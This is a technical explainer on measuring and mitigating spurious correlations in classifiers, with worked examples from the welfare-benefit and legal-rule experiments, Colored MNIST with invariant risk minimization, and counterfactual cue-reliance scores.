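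Real classifiers need not switch between two rules like this. Suppose an experimenter shows a classifier each test input twice, once with the cue pointing to the right label and once with it pointing to the wrong one. If the classifier gives the same answer both times, the input adds equally to both scores and does not affect the gap between them. If the answer changes with the cue, it is right in the aligned version and wrong in the reversed one. A few answers may do the opposite, and be wrong in the aligned version and right in the reversed one. The gap is therefore the share of inputs on which the answer moves with the cue, minus the share on which it moves against it. In principle, the gap could be zero even when the cue changes some answers, because the two shares could be equal.

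Matton and colleagues derive which inputs these would be for a classifier that makes the best possible use of its training data. When the cue and the relevant content are independent within each class, the cue adds a constant to the classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gives to label 1:

log-odds with cue s = log-odds from the content + log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]

If a cue value appears in 95% of one class and 5% of the other, it multiplies the odds of the first class by 19. The classifier then follows the cue unless the content alone would make it at least 95% sure of the opposite label. The classifier's gap therefore depends on how clear the test inputs are, and can be small on sharp photographs and large on blurry ones.

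### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy on any split is a weighted mean of the accuracies in its groups (the combinations of label and cue value),

average = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ,

where each w is a group's share of the split. The aligned split gives all or most of its weight to groups in which the cue is right, while the reversed split gives it to the conflict groups. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the a's. A weighted mean can't be lower than its smallest term, so worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on the score for every possible mix of the same groups. This is why *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses it as the target when the correlation may weaken or invert after training.

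The classifier that follows the cue on 40% of inputs has a worst-group accuracy of 57% if it treats both classes alike. Its average accuracy is 95% on a test set in which the cue is right 95% of the time. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports the difference between average and worst-group accuracy. For this classifier, the difference is 38 points on that test set but 20 on a balanced split, because the average falls to 77% while the worst group stays at 57%. The difference depends on how often the cue is right in the test set, so it is not an estimate of q.

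The same paper uses worst-class accuracy, a much weaker check, where nobody has labeled the cue. On the test set with a 95% link, most examples in each class are aligned, so worst-class accuracy is also 95% and does not reveal the problem.

On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 90.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% for ordinary training. When the training set had no exceptions to the planted correlation, these fell to 74.8% and 46.4%. The worst-group accuracy was then below the 50% expected from random guessing, which is hard to explain by an imprecise grasp of what waterbirds look like. It suggests that something misled the classifier, although a general preference for the more common class could also have contributed.

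Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy estimates, so small groups make a classifier's accuracy look more uneven across groups than it is. The toxicity benchmark CivilComments has 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight demographic identities. If a classifier were exactly 80% accurate in all 16 and each group had 100 test examples, each estimate would have a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest would be about 73% on average.

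### The follow rate

The follow rate is the share of conflict examples on which the classifier gives the label that the cue suggests. With two classes, the only wrong label is the one the cue suggests, so the follow rate is 100% minus reversed accuracy and gives no further information. The classifier in the worked example has a reversed accuracy of 57%, so its follow rate is 43%. Of those 43 points, 40 come from following the cue and 3 from ordinary mistakes that happen to match it.

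With ten classes, a wrong answer can be any of nine labels, so accuracy on conflict examples doesn't show how often a classifier follows the cue. Two classifiers could both score 57% on these examples. One follows the cue on 40% of inputs and spreads its other mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, so its follow rate, the share of conflict examples to which it gives the cue's label, is 40.3%. The other ignores the cue and spreads all its mistakes evenly, so its follow rate is 43%/9, or about 4.8%.

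In Hidayat's experiment with eight photographs per digit, the small network scored 71.3% on the shuffled split and gave the photograph's digit 26.9% of the time. For the ensemble of eight networks, the figures were 88.4% and 16.3%. The ensemble's figures add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the shuffled photographs must still have belonged to the right digit, and the same answer counted both as correct and as following the background. A random shuffle of the ten sets of photographs leaves one set in place on average, so even a perfect classifier would give the photograph's digit on about 10% of examples. Computing this rate only on conflict examples, where the photograph belongs to a different digit, avoids the problem.

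A follow rate also needs a baseline, since a classifier may give a label often for other reasons. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) build one into *UNMASK*, an automated search for shortcuts in text classifiers. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is more common when the second sentence contradicts the first. To see whether a model uses such a word, they measure how often the model predicts a contradiction for pairs that contain the word but are not contradictions. They compare this with the rate when the word is absent, and investigate further only if the difference is statistically significant. They don't treat the difference as proof, because sentences with "never" may differ from others in more than that word. This is less of a concern when the experimenter inserts the cue at random.

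Hidayat points out that a network with a low follow rate could still be using the background. For example, the background could make the network less certain, so that it chooses a third digit instead of the background's class.

### Three controls

A model trained without the planted correlation shows how hard the test splits are without its influence. Its accuracy gap should be close to zero, and any gap comes from the splits, not the planted cue. The audio experiment trained models with and without the planted sound and tested each on both test sets. Matton and colleagues use models trained on balanced data as the standard their method should approach.

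This control should have as much training data as the model under test. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They filtered Amazon reviews until every review with the word "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative, then drew a random sample of the same size for the control. They also scored how much training changed the sentiment of a word's nearest neighbors inside the model. For "movie", the score was 67.4 in the filtered data and 0.09 in the control. In a second task, they linked the word "people" to toxic comments, and the score was 28.72 with the planted link and 2.79 in the control, so a little of the change happened without any planting.

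Testing a model that has no access to the cue shows whether the intended feature is enough for the task. Hidayat trained the small network on digits without backgrounds, and it reached about 94% accuracy. With one background photograph per digit, the same kind of network classified images by the background almost every time, even though the digits were legible enough to learn.

The chance level is the score a classifier could get without looking at the input. With two equally common classes it is 50%, but if 87.5% of the test cases have the same label, always giving that label scores 87.5%. A reversed accuracy near chance has to be compared with the aligned accuracy, because it can have more than one explanation. A reversed accuracy of 50% could come from guessing, or from following the cue on 47% of inputs and applying the intended rule with 95% accuracy on the rest. Guessing would also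 score 50% on the aligned split, while following the cue that often would score 97%.

### A welfare benefit with six conditions

Some experimenters know the complete rule behind the labels and can test a classifier on each part of it. Bench-Capon (1993) did this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, long before the current work on shortcuts. The task was to decide who qualifies for a fictional benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in the hospital. An applicant has to meet all six conditions:

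1. The applicant is a woman of at least 60 or a man of at least 65.
2. The applicant paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or farther away if the spouse is an out-patient.

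Twelve features described each applicant's situation, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. The training set had 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. The 1,200 ineligible cases came in six batches of 200. Every case in a batch was made to fail a particular condition, and its other values were random.

Networks with one, two and three hidden layers scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% on 2,000 new cases from the same generator. Bench-Capon then made cases that met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 or 65, depending on sex, but in the networks with one and two hidden layers it stayed near 1 at all ages. The three-layer network, which was the least accurate on the general test, did respond to age and sex, but imprecisely, and it put the thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of 5. When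 Bench-Capon varied the distance to the hospital, all three networks gave an output near 1 at every distance.

### Why four conditions were enough

The networks could be accurate without using two of the conditions because an applicant who fails one condition usually fails others too. Bench-Capon explains this with a simplified count, which assumes that an ineligible case has an even chance of failing each condition it was not designed to fail. A classifier that checks only one condition identifies the 200 cases designed to fail it and half of the other 1,000 ineligible cases, or 700 in total. It identifies 1,000 of the 1,200 with two conditions, 1,125 with three and 1,175 with four. It also classifies all 1,200 eligible cases correctly, so with four conditions it makes only 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases and scores about 99%.

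*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeats the experiment and describes the data in enough detail for a more exact count. A random applicant meets the contribution condition 19% of the time and the capital condition 30% of the time. The marriage and absence conditions each hold half the time, so all four hold in 1.4% of random cases. A classifier that checks only these four conditions would therefore wrongly accept about 6 of the 400 cases designed to fail on age or distance, and would score 99.8% overall.

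The training set has the same property. With these probabilities, for each condition, only one to three of the 2,400 cases fail that condition alone. With so few such cases, learning all six conditions would have improved the networks' performance on the training set very little. Any four conditions fit the data about equally well, so the difficulty of the conditions probably determined which ones the networks failed to learn. Marriage and absence are single yes-or-no features, while the effects of age and distance each depend on a second feature, which makes them harder to learn.

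This differs from a planted cue in one respect, because everything the networks used was part of the true rule. They applied only some of the rule's conditions, and this shortcut worked because cases that failed one condition tended to fail others too. The same was true in the general test set, which made it an aligned split.

### Training on cases that fail only one condition

Both studies broke this correlation with a second kind of data, in which every ineligible case fails exactly one condition. Steging and colleagues call the original data type A and the new data type B. They also made two large test sets, one in which only age and sex decided the outcome and one in which only distance and patient type did. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer, taken from *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*.

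| Training data | Test: type A | Test: type B | Test: age condition only | Test: distance condition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, type A | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 cases, type A | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 cases, type B | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 cases, type B | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |
| Best constant answer | 50.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 50.0 |

After training on 2,400 type A cases, the network did no better on either condition than always giving the same answer. Twenty times as much data helped only a little. A classifier that applied four of the six conditions perfectly and did not use the other two would score 83.3% on the type B test, because it would identify four-sixths of the ineligible cases. The networks trained on 50,000 type A cases scored between 81.0% and 83.5%.

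Switching to type B data helped much more than adding type A data. With only 2,400 cases, it raised accuracy on the age condition from 52.1% to 86.4%. But it lowered accuracy on the type A test from 99.0% to 96.1%, so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the network that ignored two conditions.

Bench-Capon had seen similar gains from this kind of training in 1993. Accuracy on cases that fail one condition rose to about 98%, from 72.25% for the network with one hidden layer and from 76.67% for the network with two, but the network with three never learned the task. The output now jumped at age 45 for women and 50 for men, 15 years too early for both but with the correct five-year difference. In the 2021 networks trained with 50,000 type B cases, it jumped at the correct ages, 60 and 65.

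Steging and colleagues also tested whether such networks can learn the two difficult conditions at all. They reduced the problem to those conditions and their four features. Many ineligible applicants in this version fail only one condition, so a network has to learn both to score well. Networks trained on 50,000 type A cases scored at least 97.7% on every test, so the earlier networks did not fail because they were inherently unable to represent either condition.

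Bench-Capon stressed that the test depends on knowing the conditions in advance. Without that knowledge, nobody could have built the type B data or noticed that two conditions were missing. Real claims might resemble type B more than type A, since people with no chance of qualifying rarely apply, but Bench-Capon considered this argument inconclusive.

### Dutch tort law and the right to a fair trial

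The researchers then used an actual law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair damage. Ten yes-or-no features determine the answer through five conditions, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The duty to repair exists in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered practically all the possibilities, were almost perfect. With 500 training cases, they scored 98.2% to 99.0% on the general test, 92.8% to 95.7% when only unlawfulness decided the outcome, and 91.2% to 94.4% when only imputability (whether the act can be attributed to the person) decided it.

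The last range is less impressive when compared with the chance level. The duty exists in 112 of the 128 cases in that test set, so answering "yes" every time scores 87.5%. The network with three hidden layers scored 91.45%. If it got all 112 right, as the paper reports, it must have been wrong on about 68% of the other 16. The paper puts this error rate at 87.5%, which does not fit its accuracy table. With either figure, the network made little use of imputability.

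The composition of the data also explains this. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone, while 56 fail on unlawfulness alone. A training set with 250 negative cases would therefore contain about 4 that fail only on imputability and 15 that fail only on unlawfulness. A classifier that ignored imputability altogether would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the general test.

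Steging and colleagues compare their single-condition test sets to unit tests, which each check one component of a program. Their 2023 paper, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, applies the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They generated artificial cases from legal experts' model of Article 6. In this model, thirty-two yes-or-no facts determine five issues, and there is a violation only if all five hold.

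This time the researchers scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between predictions and labels on a scale from −100 to 100. A constant answer scores 0 by convention, however common the label is, which avoids the problem with the imputability test. After training on 5,000 ordinary cases, the networks scored 99.49 on the general test but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complex issues. Training on a tailored set of cases, in which at most one issue failed, raised the two issue scores to 98.34 and 99.08, and the general score to 99.90. The advantage was largest for small training sets. When the researchers flipped random facts in the training cases, the tailored set still gave better general scores as long as they flipped fewer than about 30%.

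## A worked case: handwritten digits with misleading colors

Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adds color to MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. The intended feature is the digit's shape, and the planted cue is its color. The dataset is simple enough that a reader can work out the best possible classifier by hand and compare it with what networks learn.

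### From digit to colored image

The researchers process each image in three steps:

1. They give it a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. They flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. They color the digit green if the final label is 0 and red if it is 1, but swap the two colors with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

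A picture of a 7, for example, has the preliminary label 1. If step 2 flips the label to 0, the 7 will usually be green in training and usually red in the test. Color matches the final label, including its errors, in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Shape matches the final label in 75% of the images in all three sets.

If the two training environments are equally large, color matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data. Steps 2 and 3 use separate random draws, so once the final label is fixed, a mismatch in shape makes a mismatch in color neither more nor less likely. The shares can simply be multiplied:

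| | Color matches the label | Color does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | Training 63.75%, test 7.5% | Training 11.25%, test 67.5% |
| Shape does not match | Training 21.25%, test 2.5% | Training 3.75%, test 22.5% |

A rule that uses color to predict the label is correct for the cells in the left column, which total 85% in training and 10% in the test. A rule that uses shape is correct for the cells in the top row, which total 75% in both.

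### The best predictor for the training data

Perhaps a rule that uses both features could beat 85%. Because the features are independent given the label, and the two classes are about equally large, the evidence from each can be added up as log-odds:

```
color:  ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
shape:  ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

both point to the same label:   1.73 + 1.10 = 2.83, or 94.4% certain
they point to different labels: 1.73 − 1.10 = 0.64, or 65.4% certain that color is right
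```

Color outweighs shape whenever the two conflict, so the best predictor always gives the same answer as the color rule. Shape affects only the predictor's confidence. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 85% on new images from the training environments, and one that reaches 85% will score 10% in the test.

A network that follows color has solved its training task, because ordinary training (ERM) only minimizes the average error on the pooled training images, and following color achieves that minimum. Low test accuracy here doesn't point to a weak network, failed optimization or too little data. More data from the same environments would bring the network closer to the color rule and its test accuracy closer to 10%. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a network that relies on the background has learned a worse rule than it could have learned from the training data.

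### When shape wins

The preference reverses when color matches the label in fewer than 75% of the training images, because the same formula then gives color lower log-odds than shape's 1.10. If color matched in 70%, its log-odds would be 0.85. The best predictor would then follow shape whenever the two conflict and be 75% accurate in any environment, although color would still affect its confidence. Reducing the label noise can also reverse the preference. If color matches the label in 85% of the training images, the best predictor favors shape when the researchers flip fewer than 15% of the labels.

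*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports an experiment that happens to check this prediction. The experiment tests on each of the three environments in turn, after training on the other two, which changes how informative color is in training. The table gives ERM's test accuracy in percent. The pooled figures assume environments of equal size.

| Color matches in training | Pooled | Color matches in test | ERM test accuracy |
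|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 90% | 72.7 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 80% | 73.2 |
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 10% | 10.0 |

The digits and the training method were the same in all three rows. ERM scored close to the shape rule's 75% when color was nearly useless in training, and it exactly matched the color rule's score when color was the better predictor.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* repeated the idea in 2026 in a numerical simulation, with "shape" and "color" variables instead of digit images. Color matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy climbed toward 99% and its test accuracy fell to 14%, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

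With two yes-or-no features, ERM's test accuracy should have stayed at 85% until p passed 0.85 and then dropped abruptly, reaching 2% at p = 0.98. In the simulation, the gap between training and test accuracy widened gradually instead. This would make sense if the shape variable was graded, so that a very clear shape could outweigh the color.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that the 2019 paper proposes, uses the information about which environment each image came from, which ERM discards. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in training environment e, the aim is to

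```
minimize    the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over all training environments
subject to  w being the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately
```

A representation that contains only color violates the condition. The best classifier would be 80% certain that a red digit has label 1 in the first environment and 90% certain in the second, so no single classifier can be best in both. If the representation contains only shape, the best classifier would be 75% certain in both environments, so the same classifier can be best in both.

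This problem is hard to solve directly because checking the condition requires training a separate classifier for each environment. The researchers therefore replaced it with a penalty. They fix the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and ask whether a slightly different multiplier would reduce the loss in any environment:

```
minimize the sum over environments of
    Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²
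```

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The color rule has pooled log-odds of 1.73. In the first environment, the correct value is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the rule is overconfident and the best multiplier for its output is 0.80. In the second, the correct value is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the rule is underconfident and the best multiplier is 1.27. The slope at w = 1 is therefore nonzero in both environments, and so is the color rule's penalty. The penalty is zero for the shape rule, but it is also zero for a predictor that always outputs zero, so the formula must also include the loss itself.

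The paper proves that, for linear models, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across unseen ones, provided the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number needed grows with the number of input dimensions. The paper offers no such proof for neural networks, and Colored MNIST has only two training environments.

These are the paper's results, as mean accuracy in percent over ten runs. The color rule's scores come from the calculation above.

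| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Color rule (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Best invariant rule (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM's training score is above the 85% ceiling for new images, so the network had probably memorized some of the training images along with their wrong labels. On the test set, it scored 7 points higher than the color rule. If it made no other mistakes, it classified by shape on about 11% of the test images where shape and color conflict.

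IRM scored 16.6 points lower than ERM in training but 49.8 points higher in the test. The grayscale network shows that a classifier can reach nearly 75% accuracy from the digits alone, so ERM's low test score is due to the color.

### Choosing the settings by looking at the test environment

A researcher who uses IRM has to choose λ and other settings, such as the learning rate. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment used accuracy in the test environment to choose settings for IRM but not for ERM. The original researchers trained IRM networks with random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They chose the ERM settings arbitrarily.

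Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original paper, measured how much this matters. For each method they tried 20 random combinations of settings, used each of three criteria to pick one, and repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows percent accuracy in the test environment with reversed colors.

| Criterion for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training environments | 10.0 | 10.1 |
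| Accuracy on a training environment left out of training | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy on images from the test environment | 30.0 | 65.2 |

The first criterion has the same flaw as ERM. On held-out images from the training environments, a network that relies on color scores about 85% and one that relies on shape scores at most 75%, so the criterion selects settings under which IRM relies on color. The second criterion leaves only one environment to train on, but IRM needs at least two to compare.

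Only the third criterion lets IRM come close to its published result, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They argue that a method for generalizing to new environments is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. IRM can find the shape rule with the right settings, but those settings cannot be identified from accuracy in the training environments. A developer who can test the settings on images with reversed colors already knows that color is misleading, and could convert the images to grayscale instead.

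Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing whole distributions of results. They trained each method 100 times with random settings on the original task, using squared error as the loss. IRM usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM network that did best on its own training objective had a clearly higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

### How a predictor that uses color can avoid the penalty

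In the same paper, Kamath and colleagues also asked whether the penalty expresses the original condition, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its color. Both bits and the label are either −1 or 1. For the original settings, their calculation agrees with the log-odds above. ERM follows color, while both exact IRM and the penalty version follow shape.

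They then changed the numbers so that shape is wrong 10% of the time, and color is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is now the better predictor as well as the stable one. The table shows what each method outputs for an image whose shape points to label 1. The last column shows the loss (half the squared error) when color is wrong 90% of the time.

| Method | Color also points to 1 | Color points to −1 | Test loss |
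|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM, penalty version with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three trained predictors give the same answers, because their outputs have the same sign as the shape bit. They differ in confidence, and the penalty version of IRM depends on color more than ERM does.

The predictor avoids the penalty because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, the correct outputs are 0.95 when shape and color agree and 0.38 when they conflict. In the second, they are 0.93 and 0.50. In both environments, the predictor is too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they conflict. A single multiplier w scales all outputs together, so changing it reduces one error but increases the other, and the slope at w = 1 is zero in both environments.

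The penalty version still selects the same predictor no matter how many environments are added, as long as color is wrong in less than 28% of the images in each. Increasing λ makes the problem worse by making the predictor depend more on color.

The failure was milder in networks trained on images with these proportions. IRM lost its advantage but still did about as well as ERM. ERM's lead became clearer when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processes the grayscale image and the color separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

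Small samples cause another problem. The researchers took three environments in which the penalty version, with λ at its limit, learns the shape rule, and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as random sampling might. No useful predictor then satisfied the condition exactly, and the method returned a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ is less fragile, but there is no established way to choose it.

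The two-bit model also shows that IRM has no built-in preference for shape over color, since the two bits play interchangeable roles. If an experimenter kept the reliability of color constant between environments and varied that of shape, the exact version of IRM would keep color and discard shape. IRM therefore finds the intended feature only if the experimenter has made that feature the stable one.

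### Stronger links between color, label and environment

A network can also satisfy the IRM condition by learning to recognize the environment. If the representation never gives images from the two environments the same value, a single classifier can treat each environment differently. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a data set, CMNIST+, that rewards this.

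In its first training environment, 90% of the images have label 1, and in the second 10% do. A parameter ρ sets how strongly three colors are linked to the labels. Images with label 0 are red with probability ρ in both environments. Images with label 1 are green with probability ρ in the first environment and blue with probability ρ in the second. A classifier can therefore guess the environment from the color, and then the label from the environment. The researchers calculate that this method is right 81.5% of the time at ρ = 0.8 and 88.3% at ρ = 0.9. Guessing from shape is right 75% of the time, because they again flip a quarter of the labels.

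In the test environment, the labels are balanced and most images with label 1 are red. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, for networks selected using only data from the training environments.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| IRM with matched representations | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
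| ERM on grayscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

IRM still beat ERM, but at the two higher settings it did no better than always giving the same answer, which scores 50%. Guo and colleagues added a second penalty to close the loophole, pushing images of the same class toward similar representations in both environments. This helped a lot at ρ = 0.8 but made no difference at ρ = 0.9.

The original data set does not expose this weakness because its two training environments are too similar. Each label is equally common in both, and the colors differ only slightly, so a network can hardly distinguish the environments. As Guo and colleagues gradually changed the training data from the original design to the new one, IRM's accuracy gradually fell.

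### Other ways to link the color to the label

In Colored MNIST, color is an effect of the label, since the researchers choose the color after they know the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, made three more versions with the same digits. In one of them, color and label share a cause:

```
label = class of the digit, flipped with probability 25%

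original version:      color = the label, flipped with probability p
shared-cause version:  color = whether the label was flipped, flipped with probability p
```

As before, p is 10% and 20% in the training environments and 90% in the test. In the shared-cause version, the random draw that decides whether to flip the label also influences the color. If the two classes are equally common, color alone does not predict the label. But a green digit probably has a flipped label, so color helps show whether to trust the shape. The best predictor for the pooled training data goes by shape on red images and gives the opposite answer on green ones. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, the same as the color rule in the original. A follow rate would not detect this shortcut, because neither color is associated with a particular label by itself.

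ERM had a test error of about 70% on this version. IRM's was 45%, only slightly better than guessing and far from the shape rule's 25%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations from a shared cause may be harder to remove and need more data. They also made a hybrid version, which uses the original mechanism for some images and the shared cause for the rest. IRM did better than ERM on all three versions, and ERM did badly on each whether it had 1,000 training images or 60,000.

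The last version links color and label by selection. The researchers color each digit at random, then keep the image with a probability that depends on whether its color matches its label. As in the original, color matches the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two training sets and 10% in the test set. But the researchers don't flip any labels, so shape alone determines the label and the best predictor doesn't need color. A network that relies on color therefore does worse than one that relies on shape, even on the training data. ERM and IRM performed about equally well here, as the researchers had predicted from their theory.

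## Scores that measure the causal effect of a feature on the prediction

Researchers can change one feature of an input, hold the rest fixed and record whether the prediction changes. This tests the feature's effect more directly than comparing accuracy across splits. Suppose a classifier labels a hand X-ray as an adult's, but as a child's once someone pastes a hospital's tag into the corner. The two images differ only in the tag, so the tag caused the change. The scores in this section are computed by repeating that comparison over many inputs and measuring how often, or how far, the prediction moves.

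### An effect on the prediction, not on the label

In a data set of IMDB movie reviews, the word "love" is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive opinion, according to *CausalSent* (2025). This association doesn't show whether the word affects the label, or whether a classifier would change its prediction if someone deleted the word. A word can also correlate strongly with the label without plausibly affecting it. In *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues point out that "and" correlates more strongly with positive IMDB reviews than "excellent" does.

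In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) estimate how much an attribute affects the label, then train a classifier so that the attribute affects its predictions by the same amount. A planted cue has no effect on the label, so any effect it has on the predictions means that the classifier uses a shortcut.

A feature's effect on the prediction is much easier to measure than its effect on the label, because we can run a classifier on both the original and the reworded review but can't observe which label the reworded review would have received. The table shows Kumar and colleagues' estimates of the effect on the label from existing data, using the simpler of their two methods. The true effect is zero in every row. A link of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means a perfect correlation.

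| Data set | Link 0.5 | Link 0.7 | Link 0.9 | Link 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Artificial sentences, common cause hidden | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Digits with misleading rotation | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The estimates get worse as the link between the attribute and the label gets stronger, because the data contain fewer examples in which the two disagree. An experimenter can create as many of these examples as necessary by editing the inputs.

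Kumar and colleagues measure an attribute's effect on the prediction with ΔProb, the change in the predicted probability when the attribute changes. In one of their tasks, classifiers judged the sentiment of tweets, and the attribute was the author's race. To change it, they used GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite the race-specific wording of each tweet. One method for making classifiers more robust had the best accuracy averaged over aligned and conflict examples, but its ΔProb was higher than that of ordinary training, so it had become more accurate without relying less on race. Some of the measured change may come from other words that GPT-3 altered, but this applies to all the classifiers.

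### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, wanted to know whether explanation tools reveal that a classifier relies on a misleading cue. For this they needed classifiers that certainly did. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class j, then checked the result with a spurious score:

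```
spurious score = P(prediction with cue = j, given prediction without cue ≠ j)
```

Suppose an experimenter gives a classifier 1,000 X-rays without a tag, and it assigns 200 of them to class j. The score excludes those 200 because they are already in class j. If adding the tag moves 720 of the other 800 to class j, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of the cues and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. A model that scores 0.5 is neither, although it relies considerably on the cue.

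The spurious score compares a classifier's predictions on the same image with and without the tag. Unlike the follow rate, it therefore can't count an image as following the cue if the classifier had already mistakenly assigned the untagged version to class j. The score can still overstate reliance on the tag if adding it damages the image, for instance by covering part of the hand. The normal models are a control for this, because they were tested on the same edits and rarely changed their predictions to the cue's class.

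A second version of the score also counts effects too weak to change the predicted class. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) count the test images for which the cue raises the predicted probability of its class by more than 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, a rise from 5% to 20% counts, even if the classifier still predicts another class.

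They used this score to find out how few planted examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They added a pattern to a handful of training images from one class, in three data sets with 50,000 or 60,000 images each. When the pattern was random pixels spread over the whole image, three planted examples were enough to raise the score significantly in all three data sets, for both classes they tried. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, but accuracy dropped when they added the pattern to every test image.

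A high score from the low-threshold version shows that the network associates the pattern with the class, while a high score from Adebayo and colleagues' version shows that the pattern overrides the rest of the image.

### Counterfactual invariance

Counterfactual invariance is the limiting case in which changing the cue never changes the prediction. A single changed prediction is evidence against it, but testing a finite number of inputs can't prove it.

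Veitch and colleagues tested whether a classifier relied on a cue that means nothing to a reader. They drew a random bit Z for each Amazon clothing review and used it to alter common words, for instance replacing "the" with "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. They then selected reviews so that Z matched the label (favorable or not) in only 30% of the training set. A classifier could therefore get 70% of the training labels right by predicting the opposite of Z. After training, they flipped the bit in every review, rewrote the words accordingly and counted how many predicted labels changed.

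They also looked for a sign of invariance that they could check without editing inputs. In this data set, the reviewer's opinion determines the text, so a counterfactually invariant classifier must give the same distribution of predictions for both values of Z among reviews with the same label. When they penalized departures from this condition during training, the share of predictions that changed with the bit fell to 1.4%.

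Meeting the condition does not guarantee invariance, because the condition applies to distributions rather than individual inputs. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in the gap between aligned and reversed accuracy.

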